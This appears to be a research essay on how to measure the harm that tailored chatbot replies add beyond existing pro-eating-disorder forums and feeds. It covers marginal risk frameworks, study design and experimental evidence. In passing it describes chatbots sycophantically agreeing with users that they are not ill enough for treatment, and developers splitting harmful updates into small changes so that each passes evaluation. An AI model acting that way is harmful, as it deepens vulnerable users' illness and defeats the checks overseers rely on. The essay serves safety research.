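# Measuring whether tailored chatbot replies add harm beyond existing pro-eating-disorder content

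## Eating disorders, pro-eating-disorder content and tailored chatbot replies

Pro-eating-disorder content is material, such as posts, images or whole websites, that encourages or sustains an eating disorder. Such content about anorexia is often called "pro-ana". People have made and shared this material since the 1990s, first on their own sites and forums and later on large social media platforms. Chatbots built on language models, which write a new reply to each message, came much later. They can produce some of the same material and tailor it to the user. A harmful chatbot reply is not evidence that chatbots add to the harm from existing content, because the same person might have found similar material on a forum.

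Does using a chatbot that tailors its replies lead to more harm than a person would have suffered with access only to pro-eating-disorder community content? If so, how much of the extra harm comes from the tailoring, and how much from other features, such as the chatbot's privacy and constant availability?

### The disorders and their milder forms

*Eating Disorders*, a booklet from the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes four common eating disorders. People with anorexia nervosa severely restrict what they eat because they intensely fear gaining weight or have a distorted view of their bodies; some think they are overweight when they are dangerously underweight. People with bulimia nervosa binge, which means they eat an unusually large amount and feel they have lost control, and then try to prevent weight gain in harmful ways. People with binge-eating disorder also binge but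 don't regularly try to prevent weight gain in these ways. People with avoidant restrictive food intake disorder eat little, or only a few foods, because they dislike a taste or texture or fear choking or vomiting.

Many patients don't fit neatly into any of these categories. The American Psychiatric Association's *Eating Disorders* lists "other specified" disorders, such as atypical anorexia, in which a person has the features of anorexia without being underweight. Body size is a poor guide to illness, since people of any weight can be very ill with an eating disorder.

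Between 2% and 5% of people have an eating disorder at some point in their lives, according to *Eating Disorders* (2025), a review in the medical journal *JAMA*. People with anorexia die at nearly six times the rate of others their age, and a quarter of those deaths are suicides.

Disordered eating is a wider term than eating disorder, covering harmful eating behaviour and attitudes whether or not the person meets the criteria for a diagnosis. *Disordered Eating and Eating Disorders in Pediatric Obesity* distinguishes the two by how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is. In an article on the University of California San Francisco's website (UCSF, 2023), the therapist Jennifer Rollin adds that people with a diagnosis show more rigidity and distress, and that the illness disrupts more of their lives. The article responded to a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier ones, which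 found disordered eating in 22% of children and adolescents across 16 countries. *The global prevalence of screen-based disordered eating and associated risk factors* gives a lower figure, 13% of high school students in 25 countries. Different questionnaires and age groups probably account for part of the gap. At either rate, a study that counted only new diagnoses could miss a good deal of harm.

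### When the illness feels like part of the self

Unlike most people with an illness, people with anorexia often don't want to be rid of it, or only half want to. Clinicians call such a disorder "ego-syntonic", meaning that patients feel it is part of their true self, as *Externalizing your eating disorder* explains, and see nothing that needs treating.

*The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia* (Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell, 2017) reviews research on what patients value in the illness. In one study it covers, 18 patients each wrote two letters to their anorexia, one addressing it as a friend and one as an enemy. The friendly letters overlapped a good deal with what 18 women in Norway told interviewers in a separate study. In these accounts, strict rules gave the day structure and made it feel safe, constant attention to food left little room for painful feelings, and losing weight was something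 to be good at. But in their letters to anorexia as an enemy, the letter writers said it had tricked them with false promises and made them lose friends. Another study in the review recruited 14 people through pro-anorexia websites, where one might expect the strongest attachment to the illness. Even there, one participant described in a single sentence both wanting and not wanting to recover.

This attachment is one of several reasons some people go without treatment. Liu, Hay and Conti (2022), in *Perspectives on barriers to treatment engagement of people with eating disorder symptoms*, analysed the reasons 56 people with symptoms gave for never having had treatment. Eleven gave ego-syntonic reasons; one 17-year-old did not want help because it would take the eating disorder away from her. Fifteen wrote of stigma or a lack of support from people around them. Five wondered whether they were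 ill enough to qualify.

*Why Young People With Eating Disorder Symptoms Do Not Seek Help* (Stadler, Moessner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,273 people aged 12 to 25 with substantial symptoms, identified through a German school-based project. Of these, 77.3% had sought no formal help for any mental health problem, even from a teacher or school counsellor. Researchers who recruit only through clinics will therefore miss most people with symptoms, perhaps especially those who would ask a chatbot to help them stay ill.

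### From websites to recommended videos

The first pro-eating-disorder forums date from the early 1990s, according to *‘You Are Not Alone, We’ve Got You’*, and by around 2000 people were running their own sites on free web-hosting services. A typical site had message boards, blogs, dieting advice and galleries of thinspiration (images or text meant to inspire extreme weight loss).

The most detailed data on who used these sites come from a 2006 survey reported in *Disordered Eating in a Digital Age* (Peebles, Wilson and colleagues, 2012). The team asked the people running 296 sites to post a link to a questionnaire, and analysed answers from 1,291 adults, nearly all women. Some 87% were not in treatment. About 31% described themselves as eating disordered by choice and 25% as sick. Asked for their most important reason for visiting in the past month, 37% chose motivation for weight loss and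 26% chose support. Three in five had felt "very" or "extremely" supported by the sites, and about as many had at some time visited a recovery site. Some of the sites presented eating disorders as a lifestyle, while others acknowledged the dangers and carried material on treatment.

The content later spread to general platforms such as Tumblr, Instagram and Twitter, where users linked their posts with searchable labels called hashtags. Users can add a hashtag without joining a group. When platforms blocked the obvious hashtags, users changed the spelling, which *Visions of recovery* also documents on TikTok.

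TikTok users can encounter pro-eating-disorder content without searching for it. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026) describe how the app's "For You" feed chooses short videos by predicting what will keep each viewer engaged, and so shows posts from accounts the viewer has never followed. They also collected 250 posts under recovery hashtags in June 2025 and found that half contained pro-eating-disorder elements, such as weight comparisons or praise of thinness.

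Online communities have thus offered both encouragement of disordered eating and emotional support throughout. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024), a comparison of eating disorder discussions on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok, notes that such communities offer emotional support and validation, but that unsafe ones may also make disordered thinking seem normal and delay recovery. This complicates any comparison with chatbots, because someone who leaves a forum for a chatbot loses the friends they made there as well as the harmful advice.

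### How a chatbot tailors a reply

Tailoring means changing a reply to fit what the system has stored or can infer about the user. The language model is usually the same for everyone, but the material it receives along with the question differs from user to user.

Ordinary chatbots tailor their replies to the user by default. Each time a user sends a message, the software combines the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into one input, and the model writes a reply based on all of it. If a user mentions early on that she is 16 and a dancer, an answer about lunch half an hour later can reflect both facts, even though no programmer wrote a rule about dancers.

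Some products add a memory feature that saves notes or passages from earlier conversations and puts the relevant ones into the input of a new conversation, perhaps weeks later. A profile works similarly, but its material comes from settings the user has filled in or account details such as age and language. If the system accepts images, a photograph can also become part of the input, and the reply can then discuss the body in the photograph.

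For *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about how generative AI might affect people vulnerable to eating disorders. They note that chatbots often mirror the user's mood and framing, and tend to agree with users in order to please them (sycophancy). They also warn that image generators let users create thinspiration showing an idealised version of themselves, with their own height, age and hair colour. These are informed judgements about what could go wrong, and the study did not systematically test how often current systems behave this way.

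Tailoring can also make a reply safer. Brittany Matheson, one of the clinicians interviewed, gave the example of a doughnut for breakfast, which may be a bad idea for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. A chatbot with no information about the user has to give both people the same answer. With a little information, its answer may still be wrong. A system that estimated risk from a photograph would miss people who are seriously ill but do not look thin. People make the same mistake, and Sharon Maxwell, another interviewee, went undiagnosed and untreated for 19 years.

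Forum members were replying to individuals before chatbots did. In the 2006 survey by Peebles and colleagues, 54% of users had posted messages on pro-eating-disorder sites and 24% had visited a chat room. A member who has followed somebody's online diary for a year may well tailor a reply better than any software could. But the diarist has to wait until that member is awake and willing to reply, and on an open board other people can read the reply and object.

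A feed tailors what a viewer sees by selecting from existing posts, based on what they have watched or liked. Two people can get entirely different sequences, even though the creators made every video for a general audience. An old-fashioned web page shows every visitor the same content.

Tailoring is therefore a matter of degree, and chatbots are near the most tailored end mainly because they can write new text for one person immediately, in private and for as long as that person wants. Comparing them only with static web pages would make them look more novel than they are.

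### Correlation, trials and effect sizes

Among respondents surveyed by Peebles and colleagues, heavier use of pro-eating-disorder sites correlated with more severe symptoms. Heavy users, who had visited the sites at least daily for a year or more, averaged 4.89 on a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 6, while light users averaged 4.0. On average, respondents said their eating disorder began at age 14.3 and they first visited such a site at 18.9. People who were already more ill may have visited more often. The sites may also have worsened an existing illness, and a survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

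This problem is called confounding, where a third factor, here the severity of the earlier illness, influences both of the things that correlate. Researchers can adjust for a confounder only if they have measured it. For example, Griffiths and colleagues examined the TikTok feeds of 42 people with diagnosed eating disorders and found that those who received more recovery videos also received more pro-eating-disorder videos. The correlation was 0.91, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People who spend longer on TikTok receive more videos of every kind, so the researchers adjusted for total viewing. The correlation fell to 0.81, which suggests that total viewing explained only a little of the pattern.

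*Risk factors for eating disorders* (Barakat, McLean and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between correlates, which occur alongside the illness, risk factors, which come before it, and causal risk factors, which change the illness when someone changes the factor.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to groups by chance, give one group the thing under test, and keep the other as a comparison arm to show what would have happened without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would readily produce, the thing under test is the likely cause.

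To express the size of such a difference, researchers often use the effect size d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals' scores spread around their average. In an invented example, researchers randomly assign 200 adults to two versions of a chatbot that gives sleep advice. A month later, the first group averages 52 on a worry questionnaire and the second averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Then d is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2, and the average person in the first group has a higher worry score than about 58% of the second group. With only 100 people in each group, that estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.08 to 0.48, so the true difference could be zero or more than twice the estimate.

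By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For comparison, the *JAMA* review *Eating Disorders* reports closely related measures from trials of two drugs that reduce binge episodes. The effect compared with a placebo was 0.24 for the antidepressant fluoxetine in bulimia and 0.57 for the stimulant lisdexamfetamine in binge-eating disorder.

The same calculation works on survey data. Heavy and light users of pro-eating-disorder sites differed by 0.89 points, and the standard deviation across the whole sample was 0.96, so d is roughly 0.9. That is larger than either drug effect, but the drug figures come from trials, whereas the people surveyed chose how often to visit the sites.

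## Defining added harm and the comparison that would show it

The claim that chatbots make eating disorders worse could mean worse than seeing no pro-eating-disorder content, worse than the community content people already read, or worse than the same chatbot without tailoring. The answer can differ a good deal between these comparisons, even for one person.

### Three comparisons for one user

Nora is an invented 20-year-old user with disordered eating. She would spend her evenings reading a pro-ana forum if she had no chatbot, but would stop opening the forum after a week or so if she had one. If researchers could run the same three months of her life five times, changing only what she can use, they could score her symptoms at the end of each run from 0 to 6, with higher scores being worse. The scores are also invented.

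| What Nora can use | Symptom score after three months (invented) |
|---|---|
| Neither the forum nor a chatbot | 3.0 |
| A tailored chatbot only | 3.8 |
| The forum only | 3.6 |
| The forum and an untailored chatbot | 3.7 |
| The forum and a tailored chatbot | 3.9 |

Compared with no pro-eating-disorder content, the tailored chatbot raises Nora's score by 0.8 (3.8 − 3.0). This comparison shows whether the replies can hurt her at all. Developers need to know this to decide whether to block such replies, and clinicians need it to advise patients who have started using a chatbot.

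The added harm is how much more the tailored chatbot raises Nora's score than the forum would. It is only 0.3 (3.9 − 3.6), because the forum would also have done her a good deal of harm. This figure matters to a regulator considering restrictions on chatbots, or to a health service dividing a prevention budget between chatbots and forums. If it were zero, removing the chatbot would send Nora back to the forum and leave her no better off.

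Her score is 0.2 higher with the tailored chatbot than with the same chatbot without tailoring (3.9 − 3.7). This difference is the tailoring effect, and it matters most to the product's designers. They might, for instance, switch off memory for users who talk about their weight and leave the rest of the chatbot unchanged. The other 0.1 of the added harm comes from features the untailored chatbot also has, such as privacy and constant availability.

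The table lists what Nora can use, regardless of what she chooses to read. A study that only rated whether chatbot replies were worse than forum posts would miss some of the difference the chatbot makes, because it may also change how long she spends on such material each night and whether she still talks to anyone on the forum.

### Added harm as a sum over five groups

No one can observe five versions of Nora's life, so researchers estimate the difference from averages over many people. Let H be a person's harm at the end of a chosen period, such as a symptom score after three months. Then

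added harm = E[H with the chatbot available] − E[H without the chatbot]

where community content is available in both cases. E stands for the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely each one is. A positive result means that the chatbot makes matters worse on average, and a negative result means that it reduces harm.

The difference should be in absolute terms, such as points on a questionnaire or extra cases per 100,000 people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how much risk AI developers should accept, points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

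An average over everyone hides very different experiences. The population divides into five groups, according to what the chatbot's arrival changes for each person:

- People who substitute use the chatbot in place of community content, as Nora does. Their harm rises if the chatbot is worse for them than the forum was, and falls if it is milder. They also lose any support they had from other members.
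- People who add the chatbot to community content carry on reading the forum and talk to the chatbot as well. Harmful replies probably make them worse, though a cautious chatbot might contradict some of what they read elsewhere.
- People who would never have met such content come across it through the chatbot, perhaps after an ordinary question about dieting. There is no earlier exposure for the chatbot to replace, so any harm from these replies is added harm.
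- People drawn towards help tell a parent or see a doctor because of something the chatbot wrote. Their harm falls.
- People who are unaffected never use the chatbot, or use it for other things, or would have fared the same without it.

Added harm is then the sum, over the five groups, of each group's share of the population times its average change in harm:

added harm = (share who substitute × their change) + (share who add × their change) + (share who would never have met the content × their change) + (share drawn towards help × their change) + (share unaffected × 0)

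The shares add up to 1. Each change covers every effect of the chatbot's availability, including delays in treatment because talking to the chatbot feels like enough. Some people fit two descriptions, such as a user who gives up the forum because the chatbot persuaded her to see a doctor. Researchers need a rule for such cases, and the simplest is to count her among those drawn towards help.

The groups are hard to tell apart because they depend on what people would have done without the chatbot. A log of Nora's conversations shows that she used the chatbot every night, but not whether she would otherwise have been on the forum, so two users with identical logs can belong to different groups.

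Clinicians' reports give a rough idea of who might be in the first two groups. Those consulted for *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), an evaluation of how language models answer eating-disorder questions, confirmed that young people with eating disorders sometimes turn to chatbots as an alternative source of guidance. Patients whose illness feels like part of who they are avoid ordinary care, and may look for AI support that does not challenge them. Many of them probably read community content already. The third group may be smaller than it seems, since TikTok's feed shows pro-eating-disorder videos to people who never searched for them. These are impressions and guesses, and they cannot replace the counts required for the formula.

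The sum can also be near zero even when one group is badly harmed, if enough people in another group benefit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of recommendations for trials that give some people access to an AI system, warns about this and advises researchers to choose which subgroups to examine before collecting data.

### The six steps of a marginal risk analysis

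Added harm is a version of what AI policy researchers call marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds to some baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. They wanted to know how much risk open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, add to that from closed models, web search and other existing tools. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their view, those studies alone could not show an increase in risk, though this did not make them wrong.

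Kapoor and colleagues adapted their steps from computer security, where the harm comes from an attacker. With some changes, the steps also work for eating disorders.

1. Identify the threat. In the original framework, this means naming the kind of misuse, the people behind it and their resources. Here there is usually no attacker. The person who asks the question is the one who gets hurt, and the question may be quite innocent. An analyst should therefore name a category of reply, such as encouragement of disordered eating or help with hiding symptoms, and the kind of user who might receive it.

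2. Describe the existing risk. This is the harm that community content does when no chatbot is available. Confounding makes it hard to estimate from surveys.

3. Describe the existing defences. Platforms remove posts and block hashtags, and on an open forum another member may object. Kapoor and colleagues note that an email filter can stop a scam message whether a person or a model wrote it. In the same way, a moderator can take down thinspiration made with AI once somebody posts it. But a private reply never reaches a moderator or another forum member, so the user depends on the chatbot's own safeguards.

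4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues count a model that gives out biological facts already on Wikipedia as merely duplicating an existing risk. A chatbot that repeats general dieting advice to someone who has read it many times may likewise add little. They also allow baselines other than the world as it is, including hypothetical ones, and an untailored version of the same chatbot is a baseline of that kind.

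5. Ask how easily anyone could defend against the new risk. The developer of a hosted chatbot can change its behaviour for every user at once, which no one can do for thousands of separate forum members. If a user runs an open model on her own computer, though, the developer cannot see the conversations or take the model back.

6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For Nora's case these would include how many users substitute, how long the harm lasts, which version of the model the evidence covers, and whether forums will stay the same once some of their members have left.

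The fourth step needs evidence about people as well as text. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a study of chatbot safety in conversations about eating disorders, cites earlier work that compared AI replies with human replies from online eating disorder communities and found differences in length, politeness, empathy and variety of content. These differences might matter for harm, but they are not a measure of harm.

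Chatbots may add harm even though the internet is already full of pro-eating-disorder content. In one of the two cases they worked through, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models added considerable risk, even though people had long used Photoshop to make sexual images of others without their consent, because users could adapt the models to produce images of a specific person and needed little skill to do so. In the other case, software that searches automatically for security flaws, they judged the added risk to be low, where attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too.

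A tailored chatbot resembles the image models in both respects, since it writes for a specific person and requires no skill. But the resemblance only makes added harm plausible. Kapoor and colleagues could point to real incidents in which the new image tools had clearly hurt people. Even a similar list of incidents for eating disorders would not show what those users would have read instead.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover risks no one has thought of. The sum over five groups partly addresses the first problem, because people drawn towards help lower the total. It leaves out benefits unrelated to eating disorders, such as help with homework, which a regulator considering a ban would have to count separately.

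Few evaluations follow such steps. Two years after Kapoor and colleagues published theirs, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools.

### Why "uplift" is the wrong word

AI safety researchers often call the difference a model makes "uplift". They usually mean a gain in what someone is able to do, such as when a chatbot helps a beginner carry out the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon.

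Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot study of this kind. They asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of such work to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless stand-in for something dangerous. Five could use the internet, and five could use the internet and ChatGPT. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group finished the task. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet group and four in the ChatGPT group. With so few people, chance could easily explain the difference.

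The comparison has the right form because both groups had the internet, just as community content is available in both halves of the formula for added harm. But in most other ways, a test of capability is a poor model for a study of eating disorders.

A chatbot can harm someone psychologically without teaching her to do anything, so a test of her knowledge can show no uplift even when she has been harmed. For example, someone who has read pro-ana forums for ten years may learn nothing new from a chatbot but still get worse because it agrees with her every night that she is not ill enough for treatment.

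The starting point differs too. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody in the internet group can complete, since otherwise there is little room for a gain to show. In an eating-disorder study, some people in the comparison arm will already be seriously ill on the first day, and during the study some will recover and others will get worse for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

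A laboratory task also ends in success or failure after a few days, while harm from conversation can build up over months from replies that would each look acceptable to a reviewer. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how risk can grow through the repetition and order of exchanges and through feedback between user and chatbot. The paper argues that this is possible but does not measure how large the risk is. Its argument is still a good reason to follow people over time instead of grading single replies.

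Finally, *Principles and Guidelines* objects that the word "uplift" implies improvement, when access to an AI system may improve an outcome, worsen it or leave it unchanged. Organisations also disagree about what the word covers. *Principles and Guidelines* found that the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute applies it to help for people who want to do harm, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, applies it to improvements from one model to the next. "Added harm" also implies a direction, so it matters that the formula can give a negative answer.

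The guidelines suggest replacing "human uplift study" with a description that names four things: the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the counterfactual (what people would have had instead). For added harm, the description might be "a randomised trial of how access to a chatbot with memory affects eating disorder symptoms in adults who already read community content, compared with community content alone". For a trial of the tailoring effect, only the ending would change, to "compared with the same chatbot with its memory switched off".

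The guidelines also have a template for reporting results, which adds the size of the effect, its confidence interval, the length of the study and a warning about how far the finding extends. Here is an invented example: among adults who already read community content, access to the chatbot with memory raised symptom scores by an estimated 0.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.35) over three months, compared with the same chatbot without memory; whether this holds for teenagers is unknown. This wording makes clear that the result concerns tailoring and does not show whether chatbots are worse than forums.

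### Objections to asking the question

Some people think it is a mistake to ask about added harm, because it is wrong for a chatbot to encourage an eating disorder whatever else is on the internet. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point with the example of two laboratories that study dangerous viruses. If each is careless enough that it might start a pandemic, one laboratory's carelessness does not make the other's acceptable.

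*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives a legal example. A man works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two of them is enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner could correctly argue that the man would have become ill without working in that mine. Courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable.

This objection is correct about responsibility. A company whose chatbot encourages Nora's illness cannot defend itself by pointing to the forum, and it has reason to fix the chatbot even if the added harm is zero. The first of the three comparisons, between the chatbot and no such content, is enough to establish that. But a health service also needs an estimate of the added harm to judge whether fewer people would be ill without the chatbot, or whether the same money would do more good if spent on moderating forums.

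Companies might also use a bad baseline as an excuse. Some already include this kind of reasoning in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's view that its release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models already have few safeguards. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had found at least six companies whose policies referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI promised in its policy to stay more protective than the competitor in question, but Williams and colleagues warn that under such rules the least careful company could set the standard for everyone.

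Pro-eating-disorder forums would be an even worse standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that European transport regulators require a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one. That rule works tolerably well for trains because existing trains are fairly safe. If a regulator treated pro-ana forums as the existing system, a chatbot could pass while doing as much damage as the forums do.

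The excuse also fails by its own logic when a harmful product reaches new people. Williams and colleagues point out that harm to mental health is likely to grow with the number of users exposed, so a second careless chatbot adds harm even if it is no worse than the first. In the formula, these new users are the people who would never have seen the content otherwise. The sensible reply to the objection is to separate the measurement from the standard, so that a regulator can measure a chatbot's added harm against pro-ana forums and still require it to be as safe as a recovery site.

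The hardest objection to answer is that the baseline is changing. The baseline in the formula is a world with community content and no chatbot, but chatbots now help write online content. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, described AI-generated articles and images spreading across the web and into search results. Their examples include news sites, travel guides and children's videos, and there is no obvious reason why pro-eating-disorder content would be exempt. If forum members paste in chatbot replies, someone who reads only the forum is also exposed to chatbot output, and comparing her with a chatbot user will understate the harm chatbots have done.

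*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for judging added risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the riskiest systems already available. The paper warns that with a post-AI baseline, each new model can look safe while the total risk climbs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers treat any rise below 0.1 points on a symptom questionnaire as too small to matter (the equivalence margin). Five chatbots come out one after another, and each raises the average score by 0.05 points compared with just before its release. Each chatbot passes, but together they leave the population 0.25 points worse off on average. A company could exploit this by splitting a harmful change into smaller updates that would each pass, a tactic that *marginal risk is bs* also describes.

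One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. OpenAI did this for biological and chemical threats in its 2025 safety framework, which compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, according to a summary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Eating disorder researchers can't assign people to the internet of 2021, so they would have to rely on older studies, and differences since then could also come from TikTok's growth or changes in moderation.

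Researchers can avoid some of the confusion by estimating two effects and labelling them clearly. The first is the effect of giving people a particular chatbot on today's internet, including its AI-made posts, which a trial can measure. The second is the effect of all chatbots together compared with the years before them, which researchers can only estimate from historical data, with much more uncertainty. If people in a trial's comparison arm can use other chatbots, the trial measures only the effect of adding one more, not the harm of chatbots in general.

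## Setting the baseline: what the content does to people who see it

How much harm a chatbot adds depends partly on how much harm community content already does. The best causal evidence on that harm comes from short experiments on young women. A few other studies followed people for weeks or months without controlling what they saw.

### Experiments with websites and videos

*Pondering Pro-Anorexia Websites* (Eating Disorders Review, 2007) describes the first sizable experiment, run by Anna Bardone-Cone and Kamila Cass of the University of Missouri. They looked at more than 300 pro-anorexia sites and then built a typical one, with a chat board, dieting advice and a thinspiration gallery. They randomly assigned 235 female students to spend 25 minutes on this site (84 women), a fashion site with average-sized models (76) or a home décor site (75).

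Afterwards, the women who had seen the pro-anorexia site were in a worse mood than the others. They had lower social self-esteem, felt less confident about their appearance and thought of themselves as heavier. They also said the site had made them more likely to exercise and to think about their weight that day or the next.

Nobody checked whether the women did so. They had to judge how they would have behaved without seeing the site, and someone who has just spent 25 minutes on a pro-anorexia site can probably guess what the researchers expect. The changes in mood and self-esteem are more convincing because the women answered those questions without estimating the site's influence.

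In *Impact of exposure to pro-eating disorder websites on eating behaviour*, Jett, LaPorte and Wanchisn (2010) had women students with no history of an eating disorder view either pro-eating-disorder sites, health and exercise sites, or tourist sites for an hour and a half. Among those who saw the pro-eating-disorder sites, weekly calorie intake fell by about 20% after the exposure. Participants said they had used techniques from the sites and described strong emotional reactions. Jett and colleagues report that the changes persisted for three weeks after the study ended.

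This is the most worrying result in the experimental literature, but the 20% drop is a change over time within one group. Estimating how much of it the sites caused would mean subtracting the change among the women who saw tourist sites. If, hypothetically, their intake also fell by 5% because being in a study made them watch what they ate, the sites would account for only 15 percentage points.

The persistence also needs confirmation. In *#Fitmom*, an experiment on women who had recently given birth, those who viewed body-focused social media posts were more dissatisfied with their bodies than a control group immediately afterwards, but not a month later. The posts were milder than pro-eating-disorder sites and the experiment measured a feeling, so both results may be right.

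A much shorter exposure to TikTok videos had a small effect. Blackburn and Hogg (2024), in *#ForYou?*, randomly assigned 273 women aged 18 to 28 to watch seven to eight minutes of either pro-anorexia videos or neutral ones about nature, cooking, animals and comedy. Body satisfaction, measured on a nine-point scale, fell by an average of 0.44 points among women who saw the pro-anorexia videos and 0.17 points among the others, a difference of 0.27 points, or about 0.16 standard deviations. The pro-anorexia videos also made women slightly more inclined than the neutral videos did to adopt society's beauty standards as their own, again by about 0.16 standard deviations.

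Women who watched the neutral videos also became less satisfied with their bodies. Blackburn and Hogg suggest that answering the same questions about their bodies twice in a short time may have made the women more critical. The neutral videos also showed two minutes of ordinary arms, legs and hands, which may have been enough to prompt comparisons. A study with no comparison arm would have put the effect at 0.44 points, about 60% too high.

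Of the 838 people who agreed to take part in this experiment, 555 left too much of the survey blank for the researchers to use their answers. Most of them stopped before the video, while answering questions about their body image or eating. The video can't have driven those people away, so the two groups probably remained comparable. But the women who find it most upsetting to think about their bodies may be missing from the results.

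### The pooled figures

*A Meta‐Analysis Examining the Influence of Pro‐Eating Disorder Websites on Body Image* (Rodgers, Lowy and colleagues, 2016) pooled nine studies of exposure to these sites, though not every study measured every outcome.

| Outcome | Number of studies | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|
| Negative mood | 3 | 1.00 |
| Dieting | 6 | 0.68 |
| Body dissatisfaction | 5 | 0.41 |
| Bulimic symptoms | 4 | 0.22 (not statistically significant) |

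By the usual convention, the effect is large for mood, medium for dieting and between small and medium for body dissatisfaction. Rodgers and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on bulimic symptoms, but the p value they report (0.73) implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.0 to 1.5, so the four studies are compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect. The same calculation for body dissatisfaction gives a much narrower interval, about 0.14 to 0.68.

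These figures would be a good baseline if all nine studies were randomised trials, but Rodgers and colleagues included any study that examined the relationship between exposure and these outcomes, which could include surveys. An earlier systematic review, *The Effects of Viewing Pro-Eating Disorder Websites* (2013), covers seven studies. Three dealt with dieting and exercise, and only two of those suggested causation. Two of the seven found more body dissatisfaction, perfectionism and desire to be thin among people who viewed the sites, but showed only an association. The six dieting results in the later meta-analysis therefore probably did not all come from trials.

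Mixing the two kinds of study probably inflates the average, because surveys such as the one by Peebles and colleagues can show large differences that the sites may not have caused.

The effect on mood is the largest in the table, but it may be the least informative about eating disorders. Bardone-Cone and Cass's mock site included photographs of severely emaciated women. A student with no eating disorder may feel distressed after seeing them without becoming more likely to diet. Someone who already uses such sites might feel comforted by them and still get worse.

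Newer reviews of these websites have not settled the matter. Mento, Silvestri and colleagues (2021) reviewed 12 studies published since 2015 in *Psychological Impact of Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Adolescent Females*. They write in their summary that pro-anorexia and pro-bulimia blogs play an important part in causing the illnesses, yet they conclude that the sites do not cause eating disorders but can encourage them. Many of the studies described what the sites contain or what kind of person visits them, and studies of this kind cannot establish either claim.

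### Weak and null results

There is much more research on images of idealised bodies, and it shows smaller effects. *Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?*, a paper on a Chinese social media trend, summarises a meta-analysis of experiments that measured body dissatisfaction before and after people saw such images. The average increase was trivial (d = 0.03). In groups at risk of an eating disorder it was 0.34, while general samples became very slightly less dissatisfied. An average near zero can therefore include harm to at-risk people, who matter most here. Pro-eating-disorder content is more extreme than a fashion photograph, so its average effect could well be larger.

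*Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026) found 58 articles on TikTok, eating disorders and body image. It cites two meta-analyses with different results. One found that idealised bodies harmed viewers' body image more in TikTok videos than in Instagram photographs. The other found no significant association between body image and how long, how often or how intensely people used short-video apps. Both can be correct, because the first pooled experiments that controlled what people saw, while the second pooled studies of usage that counted an hour of cooking videos the same as an hour of thinspiration.

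In one experiment in their review, researchers showed participants videos of what somebody had eaten in a day, with or without calorie counts. The counts made no difference to shame, guilt, envy or the intention to change one's diet. This is only one result, but it suggests that numerical detail is not always what makes a video harmful. An evaluator who rated content only by how much usable information it contained might therefore miss some of the harm.

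### Following people for weeks or months

Researchers have to follow people over time to find out whether the content makes them ill, because a single viewing cannot show this. They have rarely done so. Kruger and colleagues found only two longitudinal studies of TikTok and eating disorders or body image. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), in *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, point out serious weaknesses in both.

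Suppose Ruth watches an hour of extreme dieting videos every day and has severe symptoms, while Ellen watches none and has mild symptoms. Ruth's symptoms could be worse because the videos harmed her or because she was already ill when she started watching. It is more informative to check whether Ruth's own symptoms get worse after a month in which she watches more than usual. Researchers call the first comparison "between-person" and the second "within-person".

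One of the two studies, by Maes and Vandenbosch, made the within-person comparison. They questioned 229 Belgian girls three times over about nine months and found no sign that changes in TikTok use led to changes in body image, or the reverse. But Griffiths and colleagues judge that the study had far too few participants to detect such effects. The study also measured overall TikTok use, and most of what the girls watched may have had nothing to do with bodies or food.

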